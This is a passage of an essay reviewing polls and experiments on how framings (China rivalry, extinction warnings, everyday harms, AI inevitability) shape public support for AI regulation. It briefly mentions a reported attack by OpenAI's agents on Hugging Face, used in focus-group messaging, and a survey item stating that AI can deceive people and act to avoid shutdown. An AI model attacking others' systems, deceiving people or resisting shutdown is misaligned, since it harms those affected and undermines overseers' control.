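In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick found little evidence that foreign security threats reduce polarisation, although many people expect them to. She studied congressional speeches, opinion polls and a survey experiment that emphasised a security threat from China. Reactions depended more on the domestic politics of the moment.

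Myrick's findings suggest that warnings about China will not bring Republicans and Democrats together on AI regulation. Republicans already care more about American leadership in AI, and President Trump cites the race to argue against new rules. A message about the race might therefore change his supporters' views but not Democrats' views, which would widen the gap between the parties. If leaders of both parties cited China as a reason for the same rule, the gap might not grow.

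A survey experiment on trade in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017) points to a different effect. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim varied whether Americans and people in a partner country would gain or lose from a trade policy. Americans gave more weight to gains for their own country. Some of those who saw trade as a competition also cared about how much better their country did than the other, and preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt the partner to one that helped both.

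A voter who thinks about AI this way could reject a rule that makes Americans safer if it also helps China catch up, and might accept a rule that costs American companies money if it costs China more. The comparison with trade has limits, because a serious AI accident could harm both countries. Someone who expects such an accident has less reason to treat every Chinese loss as an American gain.

### Rules that a rival can make more popular

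Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She was talking about policymakers, but voters could also see China as a reason either for or against a rule. Their view depends largely on whom the rule restrains and what they fear China will do.

People who fear that China will overtake the United States have a reason to oppose rules that slow American developers, while those who fear that it will steal American models or use them for cyberattacks have a reason to want better security. Export controls address both fears because they deny China chips or models that it could use to catch up or to attack. The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of rule, but no experiment has yet confirmed its predictions.

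| Rule | Whom it restrains | Effect of the message "China will overtake us" | Effect of the message "China will steal or misuse our AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or lengthy tests before release | American developers | Less support | Little change, or more support if the tests look for ways to misuse a model |
| Protection of models against theft | American developers and foreign thieves | More support, unless it causes long delays | More support |
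| Export controls | American sellers and Chinese buyers | More support | More support |
| Safety standards agreed with China | Developers in both countries | More support if people expect China to comply, less if they expect it to cheat | Probably less support |

The polls fit part of this pattern. Republicans care more about leading in AI, and they also support export controls more. A message about China might therefore increase support for a package that contains export controls while reducing support for the licensing rules in the same package. A survey that asked only about "more regulation" could then show no change.

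Support for rules that limit both countries depends on whether people think China would take part. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, respondents put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values at 48% on average, and the chance that they could cooperate to prevent AI surveillance that violates privacy at 40%. An agreement with China on safety would therefore probably win support more easily than one on surveillance, but neither average measures how many Americans would accept limits on their own developers in return.

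## Do warnings of catastrophe persuade more than warnings of everyday harm?

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity make people take that danger more seriously. But in the few direct comparisons, warnings about more familiar harms, such as job losses, do more to make people want to act. Campaigners still promote the extinction message. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), groups that fear AI could evade human control are recruiting content creators, including some who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips, to warn the public.

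A warning can change what people believe, what they prioritize, which rules they support or what they do. Most message tests measure only one of these.

| What changes | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|
| Belief in the danger | Ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction |
| Priority | Ask which two issues matter most |
| Support for a rule | Ask whether developers should have to test models before release |
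| Action | Offer a real petition and count the signatures |

### Extinction headlines and belief

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They recruited participants through Prolific, an opt-in panel, between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

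The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's average ratings compared with the control group. A dagger marks changes that are not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12† |
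| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36† | +0.07† |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42† | +0.11† |

The headlines led respondents to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about capability on a 10-point scale. Those ratings rose by 0.31 points, which was not significant after the correction.

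Critics say extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. The only sign of this was in May, when people who had read the existential headlines expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact. That result narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June's larger sample. June participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

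The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to support the broader claim that one worry about AI usually adds to the others. This seems right for individual readers, who can worry about two things at once. Institutions may behave differently, because it is harder for a legislature to pass two AI laws in one session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' attention.

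Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and about AI policy, but the article reports results only for beliefs. Those results show that extinction warnings can make people more concerned, but not whether the added concern has any further effect.

### Has fear of losing control faded?

Some campaigners argue that years of extinction warnings have backfired. They say a 2025 survey shows that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risks, conducted the survey among about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland.

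Trippenbach and Scala, who both work for Seismic, have described the trend differently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites the same survey among polls that show concern about loss of control "holding steady" at around 60%. The 36% and the 60% presumably come from different questions, and since Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, the 67% from two years earlier probably comes from another survey. If so, the fall from 67% to 36% is poor evidence that people became less worried, because the questions were different and may have been asked in different countries.

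Later American polls show no sign that concern about controlling AI has collapsed. In the 2026 polls by the AI Policy Institute and AP-NORC, large majorities wanted government to act to keep AI under human control. Those answers don't measure how worried people feel, but people who had stopped caring about control would be unlikely to answer this way.

### Why so few believers make AI a priority

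The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in the United States, taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

These figures are enough to work out roughly how belief and priority overlap.

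| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not, or are unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of those who think extinction is likely put AI in their top two priorities, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding alone could explain that difference, so that belief seems almost unrelated to whether a voter makes AI a priority. The table also implies that most people who make AI a priority don't think extinction is likely. They presumably have other reasons, such as concern about jobs or children.

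The title's claim that voters "don't care" is too strong, because respondents could name only two issues, and someone who picked the cost of living and health care may still care a great deal about AI. Still, it is strange to expect the end of humanity and rank two other issues above it, and there are several possible explanations.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, those already most exposed to AI. He also compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it.

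Voters may also expect extinction to be a long way off. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 10 years and 22% within 50. In the same survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. These figures are old, but a voter who expects a disaster decades away could reasonably choose a candidate based on a current concern such as rent.

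Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines reactions to a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the people surveyed, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, which 36% mentioned, often naming climate change. This is only indirect evidence about people who expect extinction, because most of them probably agreed with the statement.

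Some of the 27% who called extinction "likely" may not believe it. Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, and some may have had no real opinion or been expressing a general dislike of AI. Others may believe extinction is likely but think no candidate could do anything about it, which would leave them little reason to vote on the issue.

A few follow-up questions could help separate these explanations. If distance in time is the reason, people who expect extinction within ten years should rank AI much higher than those who expect it within fifty. If powerlessness is the reason, people who think government could prevent the disaster should rank AI higher than those who don't. If Jain is right, a visible accident should move AI up the list quickly, even if nobody's estimate of the risk changed.

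### A real incident in place of famous names

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, offers some evidence on the effect of a visible accident. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show their reaction from moment to moment. Engagious held sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. These were focus groups of unstated size, so the results are not estimates for the electorate. Engagious also doesn't name a sponsor.

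Engagious recommends a message that starts with familiar problems and works towards catastrophe:

1. Current harms, including lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging harms, with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as the example.
3. Future harms, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
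4. Rules, including government tests, incident reports, a "kill switch", export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

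The incident is one plausible cause of the change, but there are others. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users didn't think it applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the two scripts, and reactions can vary a lot between a few small groups.

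In the July sessions, participants supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a finding that may matter more to campaigners. The Hugging Face story therefore seems to have changed what people believed more than which rules they wanted. People might still need to believe in catastrophe to support stricter measures, such as a ban on more powerful models, but the six rules did not include such a ban.

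Conservative participants accepted regulation grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and found specific rules easier to accept than the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that government would enforce them badly.

### Naming the people in charge

*UK Compass*, by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, tested a message about who controls AI, using YouGov data from December 2025 with an effective sample of 2,774 UK adults. Respondents chose between regulating AI to rein in the power of billionaires and a pro-business alternative. The billionaire frame was the only one tested that appealed to voters for both the left-wing Greens and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred it.

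The message was tested against a pro-business argument that was likely to struggle, since 68% of people in the same survey said AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations" and only 10% said it would benefit the working or middle class. The result shows that people across the political spectrum already agree with the message, but not that hearing it changes anyone's mind or that it would beat a warning about extinction. The message may also work differently in the United States, where Republican leaders have close ties to some of the billionaires in question.

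The study also used dial tests to compare five policy messages. The highest-scoring messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages that lacked a responsible person or a concrete plan did well while people were listening, but lost support once people had thought about them. A typical extinction warning describes an enormous consequence but often no clear culprit or remedy. On this evidence, it might do better if it named a company and a rule, although the study's summary reports no test of that.

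Randomised experiments have also tested messages about other harms. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three waves with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read either a short message, for at least 30 seconds, or no message, then answered questions about AI and about policies to prevent it from causing harm. Every message was about what AI is and how it can be biased. One, for example, compared AI to an amplifier that turns up the bias in society. The experiments therefore cannot show whether warnings about bias work better than warnings about extinction.

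A small FrameWorks Institute pilot with 250 people suggests that a simple explanation of AI could make catastrophe seem less plausible. Participants read definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. The two most effective definitions made people less likely to think of AI as sentient or conscious. People who see AI this way may find it harder to imagine it turning on humanity, although AI would not need to be conscious to cause a disaster.

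Environmental warnings also seem to work. In an experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors, negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation.

### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with everyday harms more directly. The team included the two Seismic staff, one author from the agency Blue State and one from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans from several online panels and weighted the results by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

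The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They used a method called MaxDiff, in which each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, and a message's score depends on how often people picked it as most or least compelling.

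Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which did well whatever the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

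The random selection of messages kept the comparison fair, but the study had no control group and did not assign anyone to read about just one theme. It also recorded what people thought would move them rather than what they actually did. The researchers' focus groups cast doubt on the result for jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

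MaxDiff scores are also relative, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages made people want to sign a petition. The test shows only that the other themes did better than existential risk, which is not enough to support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme".

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, has run a test closer to what campaigners need because it measures willingness to act. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal, planned experiments with eight conditions each in Britain and the United States. A randomised study of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, then measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These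 scores rank the harms against each other and do not show what share of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The danger that most alarms people may differ from the one they will act on. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harms were the most likely to prompt action. This may be because people can oppose a local data centre at a planning meeting but have no similar way to oppose a weapons programme.

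### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail to mobilise people. First, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. Something that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, far more than most people would guess. Third, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

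The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from other fields and have not confirmed them in experiments on AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential threats became more inclined to believe in them, which counts against a simple version of the first barrier. Those people could still have avoided acting on the belief. The second barrier would better explain doubt about the speed of progress than why people who already expect extinction don't rank AI higher. The self-reference effect fits the evidence best, since it would also account for the gap The Argument found between belief and priority.

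Search data also seem to suggest that warnings of everyday harm persuade more. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. One possible explanation is that parents can easily imagine such a loss, but the suicide may also have received more coverage than the statement. And searching for "AI regulation" does not mean that someone will sign a petition or vote differently.

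However, a catastrophe can also feel familiar. The 1983 film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, influenced opinion, which is an obvious objection to the paper's argument. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, real incidents should make AI catastrophe easier to imagine, as the Hugging Face story apparently did in the dial tests.

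How a warning is told also affects how well it persuades. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. The other stories came from real news reports. But personal stories don't always persuade. In the MaxDiff test, one of the worst-performing messages about mental health described a user who called AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

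People don't always see threats to children as immediate, either. Respondents to *UK Compass* were very worried about threats to children, bioweapons and loss of control over nuclear weapons, but thought all three less likely than loss of privacy or the replacement of low-paid jobs.

### What should campaigners lead with?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with everyday harms and then use the resulting pressure to win broad rules. A law passed because chatbots harmed teenagers could require safety tests, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protections, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became a single cause, the environment. Alex McCoy, who works to build support on the left, likewise tells Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that jobs and other present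 concerns "are the things that people are feeling right now".

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht agrees that support for AI rules does not come mainly from arguments about loss of control. He thinks a successful movement would have to draw on jobs, the environment, inequality and dislike of technology companies. But he advises against building one, and warns that it would have to paint with "a fairly broad brush". Supporters who join because of electricity bills may want different laws from those who fear extinction.

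The case for leading with catastrophe rests partly on this difference. Public anger about chatbots could produce age limits and parental controls, and politicians could then consider the problem solved. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this may happen, and that opponents could dismiss campaigns about everyday harms as moral panic. According to Transformer, safety advocates have long worried that everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation altogether. A person who fears losing their job has no particular reason to support a compute threshold or a test for whether a model can help build a bioweapon. Advocates who want those rules can also point out that extinction warnings raise concern without making people care less about other harms.

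The dispute depends mostly on whether concern about everyday harms carries over to support for rules on frontier models, which none of these studies tests. Engagious suggests that the two kinds of warning can work together if everyday harms come first, but it did not try the reverse order. The MaxDiff test and the British experiment favour using everyday harms to recruit people, while the focus groups suggest that people can support several frontier rules without believing in catastrophe.

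The best opening message probably also depends on the rule and the audience. Campaigners for age limits on chatbots don't need to mention extinction, but those who want AI models tested for bioweapons risks have to explain at some point why such weapons are a danger. In the MaxDiff test, the oldest respondents and Trump voters were the most receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction.

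## Does the claim that AI cannot be stopped weaken demand for rules?

There is little sign that the claim weakens demand for rules. Most Americans expect companies to build far more capable AI, and most also want strict rules for it. But no known experiment has randomly assigned people to read that AI cannot be stopped and then measured their support for rules.

### Three claims in one

Someone who says that AI cannot be stopped may mean that it will keep advancing, that no government can slow it, or that rules are therefore pointless, and each of these claims is an argument against different rules.

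| Claim | What would make it true | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep advancing | Somebody, somewhere, goes on improving it | Hopes for a permanent worldwide ban |
| No government can slow AI | Laws have no effect on how fast developers work | Bans, pauses and licences meant to buy time |
| Rules are pointless | Laws change neither the pace of AI nor how people build and use it | Every rule |

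Rules can be useful even if AI cannot be stopped, because most of those in the usual policy packages are meant to make AI safer while companies continue to develop it. A testing requirement applies to whatever model comes next, and liability compensates people injured by that model. Seat-belt laws similarly saved lives while cars kept improving. The claim that AI cannot be stopped would make rules pointless only if a rule had to stop the technology to be useful.

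Rules could be useful even if no government could slow AI, because a developer can report accidents without working more slowly. The claim that governments can't slow AI also conflicts with the race argument, which assumes that strict rules slow American developers down.

A more careful version of the claim is that a government can slow its own companies but not foreign ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledged this difficulty while calling for a slowdown. "What we need to do is not stop. We need to slow down," he said, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026). Asked whether that made sense when China would not slow down, he called it "the toughest dilemma". He thinks a slowdown is possible but risky.

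Others doubt politicians will act, even if they could. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said of Congress that not acting is "kind of all they do", according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of his interview. He wanted the federal government to do much more but added, "I'm not saying a moratorium." Ron Theusch, the truck driver who expected AI to evolve whatever he did, was talking only about himself. His main worry, according to the Los Angeles Times, was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A person can feel powerless in this way and still think Congress could pass a useful law.

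### Slow down, but do not stop

In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September 2026, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most also said that the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. More people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

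CBS links the reluctance to stop AI to competition with other countries and to hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs. Someone can want AI to continue for those reasons and still believe that a government could stop it. Daniel Colson, the director of the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that voters did not see stopping AI development "as an option", which could mean either that they thought it was impossible or that they didn't want it. He added that they overwhelmingly wanted development with guardrails.

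A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week asked 1,277 adults similar questions online over four days, ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. Asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

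Wanting to slow down and wanting to be faster than China can be consistent. President Trump said that month that the United States was leading China "by a pretty good period", and a voter who believes him could want to give up some of that lead to be more cautious. The many Americans who think China is already ahead would find it harder to reconcile the two goals, because China would have to slow down too. Some respondents may have approved of both goals without comparing them. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to compare them, most chose safety, although the pollster did not tell them that this would mean losing America's lead.

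Both polls came just after Amodei's appeal. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so some respondents may have repeated a position they had just heard. But most of YouGov's respondents already thought in May, before the appeal, that AI was moving too fast.

A pause on AI can have wide support even when few people want to stop AI altogether. In the Bryson Gillette survey of autumn 2025, nearly two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, while 30% said that nobody should ever develop "superhuman" AI. Such a pause would be temporary and would not affect existing medical or office software. The AI Policy Institute's polling shows that support for a temporary ban also depends heavily on the alternative.

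### Expecting advanced AI and wanting rules for it

Of the 2,000 adults in the Bryson Gillette survey, 75% thought somebody would develop "expert-level" AI and 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. The survey described expert-level AI as systems that can pursue complex goals by themselves and match skilled human experts at many tasks.

Many people who expected expert-level AI still wanted rules. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Since 75% expected expert-level AI, at least 48% of respondents both expected it and supported heavy regulation.

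Around half of respondents also expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. At least a fifth therefore wanted strict rules while expecting weak ones, so doubting that the government will act evidently does not stop everyone from wanting it to.

Among survey respondents grouped by how accurately they judged what AI can already do, the groups most certain of AI's arrival were also the most cautious. This suggests that expecting AI does not make people see rules as futile.

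| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Expect expert-level AI | Want it never, or only once proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 71% |
| Moderate | 74% | 58% |
| Low | 59% | 45% |

People who called themselves advanced or expert in AI also fit this pattern. They were more likely than average to think something would prevent expert-level AI (25%), yet 46% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group.

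The pattern is a correlation and may have little to do with inevitability. People scored higher on knowledge if they recognised that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. High scorers therefore knew more about the dangers, which could explain their caution. A fairer test would compare people who have the same knowledge of AI but disagree about whether its arrival is certain.

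The survey also asked what will happen, not what governments could do. A respondent who expects superhuman AI may think Congress could prevent it but will choose not to. Before answering, all respondents read that companies such as Google and OpenAI were working on expert-level AI, which probably made its arrival seem more likely.

### Quotations without names

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal plans to block state AI laws. The survey combined a national sample with extra respondents in six states. Respondents rated five quotations from public figures in random order, without knowing who had said them.

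| Speaker | Main point of the quotation | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | Not stated |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% | Not stated |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | America must help its companies win and cut red tape | 35% | 21% |
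| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

None of the five quotations contained the claim that AI cannot be stopped. Only Sacks's was about a race, and the tested passage did not name China. Andreessen described a moral obligation to bring AI about, which would be unnecessary if AI were inevitable. Altman came closest because he described AI's future contribution as a fact, but he was arguing that people should welcome it.

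The two critical or cautionary quotations did best, and Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are "skeptical of accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. The result for Sacks supports this conclusion only weakly, because more voters agreed with him than disagreed and about 44% did neither.

The quotations also differed in much more than their view of AI. The Pope asked engineers to act morally, which few people would object to. Sacks asked for several things, including less red tape and the most AI infrastructure in the world, so a voter who disliked data centres had a reason to disagree even if they wanted American companies to win. Because every respondent rated statements, the test shows which ones people liked but not whether reading any of them changed support for a rule.

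### Acceptance or protection?

Psychology offers two opposed predictions about how the inevitability claim would affect demand for rules. One is that people come to like what they think is certain. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested this before the 2000 presidential election by giving people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, but people without a party preference did not. In a second study, of students facing a change in tuition fees, expectations also influenced what the students considered desirable.

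Kristin Laurin (2018) questioned people shortly before and after San Francisco restricted the sale of plastic water bottles, Ontario extended its smoking ban, and Donald Trump took office in 2017. In all three cases, people rationalised the change more once it had taken effect, adjusting their views or memories to make it easier to live with. They had already known the change was coming, so expecting it had not been enough to produce the full effect.

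If AI works the same way, hearing that it is inevitable might make people like it more. That would not necessarily reduce support for rules, since people who accept cars can still want speed limits. Neither study asked whether people wanted limits on the thing they had come to accept. The effect might also be small, because people without a stake in the 2000 election did not adjust their views, and voters rarely make AI a priority.

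Two of Laurin's three cases were restrictions, so the same tendency could also help AI regulation. An audit law, for example, might become more popular once it took effect. A politician who says that AI rules are certain to come might make voters somewhat more willing to accept them, as the industry hopes to do for AI by calling it inevitable.

The opposite prediction is that people who expect a threat will demand protection from it. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, point out that workers have often called for regulation against threats to their jobs. They argue that both self-interest and concern for society shape opinion on AI rules. Their earlier experiment with a message about automation fits this prediction, though only for people who knew more about technology. On this view, someone like Theusch, who expects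 self-driving trucks on his route, has more reason to want a law if he thinks they are certain to come.

Acceptance and demand for protection can also grow together. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom had direct exposure to generative AI. Those exposed became more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy, but did not feel more at risk themselves. Personal insecurity, the usual explanation for demand for protection, therefore does not account for the change. However, the experiment did not measure support for AI rules or test the claim that AI cannot be stopped.

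A direct test would randomly assign people to read that AI will keep advancing, that no government can slow it, or something unrelated. Researchers would then ask separately about a ban on more powerful models, tests before release and liability for harm. If the inevitability claim makes people think action is futile, support should fall most for the ban, which only works if government can stop development. If the claim makes people want protection, support for tests and liability should rise. Researchers should also ask whether each rule would work, because voters may still call a rule a good idea after they stop expecting it to work.

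## Can voters who know little use reliable shortcuts on AI policy?

Voters who know little can sometimes use reliable shortcuts, but they have had few good ones on AI policy so far. A shortcut works best when voters know who supports a rule and what those supporters want from it. AI companies have mixed motives for backing a safety law, experts disagree about the danger, and the American parties said little about AI in the years up to 2025.

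### Why knowing little might be enough

Few people know how language models work. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They asked whether language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules or by copying the human brain. Of the 3,304 people in the control group, 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, even though they could earn money for being right. Random guessing would have produced 33%. Someone who thinks a model follows rules written in advance may also think its developer can simply delete a dangerous ability, and so see less need for tests.

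The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that it is reasonable for most voters to know little about politics. Suppose a good AI law would be worth $10,000 to a household, and one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it passes. The household's expected gain from studying the law is then $10,000 / 10,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. The gain is far larger for a voter who also counts the benefit to everyone else, but few people seem to think this way, given how little most voters know about politics.

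Voters might still choose well without studying an issue if they can rely on simpler cues. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2023) lists party labels, statements by opinion leaders and a voter's own finances among the possible cues. The political scientist Samuel Popkin gave the example of President Gerald Ford, who tried to eat a tamale without removing the corn husk while campaigning in Texas in 1976. Popkin thought Mexican-American voters had good reason to be suspicious, because familiarity with a group's culture is an easy test of whether a politician understands its problems.

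Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, agrees that the test was easy but questions whether it was reliable. Nobody knows whether Ford cared less about Mexican Americans than his opponent, Ronald Reagan, did. A voter who judges a senator on AI by whether he can describe a chatbot has the same problem. The description shows how familiar the senator is with the technology, but not whether he would vote for outside audits.

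Better evidence comes from November 1988, when Californians voted on five competing initiatives on car insurance and related legal fees. The measures were technical, and none matched the position of either major party. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million, trial lawyers about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked voters what the initiatives would do and whether they knew the industry's position on each one, then compared how they had voted.

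The table shows by how many percentage points three groups differed from voters who knew both the details and the industry's position. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll : Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* names the sponsors, and its *STATE ELECTION RETURNS* gives the results.

| Initiative and sponsor | Knew only the industry's position | Knew only the details | Knew neither | Voted yes statewide |
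|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, trial lawyers | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 | 41.0% |
| 101, a legislator and an insurance executive | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 13.3% |
| 103, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 | 51.1% |
| 104, the insurance industry | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 25.3% |
| 106, the insurance industry | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 46.7% |

Voters who knew little except the industry's position voted almost exactly like the best-informed group. On all five initiatives, they matched that group more closely than did voters who knew the details but not the industry's position. Only Nader's initiative passed, although the industry outspent consumer activists by more than 30 to 1.

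Lupia's measure of knowledge exaggerates the match because it gave people credit for answers they left blank and so counted some guessers as well informed. Under a stricter measure, which rewards only correct answers and deducts points for wrong ones, the gap with well-informed voters is 3 to 8 points for poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who did not. Knowing the industry's position still made a large difference, but it did not fully replace knowledge of the policy.

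Voters were also not randomly assigned to learn the industry's position, so those who learned it during the campaign may have followed politics more closely in other ways. It is also unclear whether voting like well-informed people means voting well. On Proposition 7, a later California initiative, voters who knew facts about the measure were no more likely than others to vote in line with their own preferences.

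### Mistakes that do not cancel out

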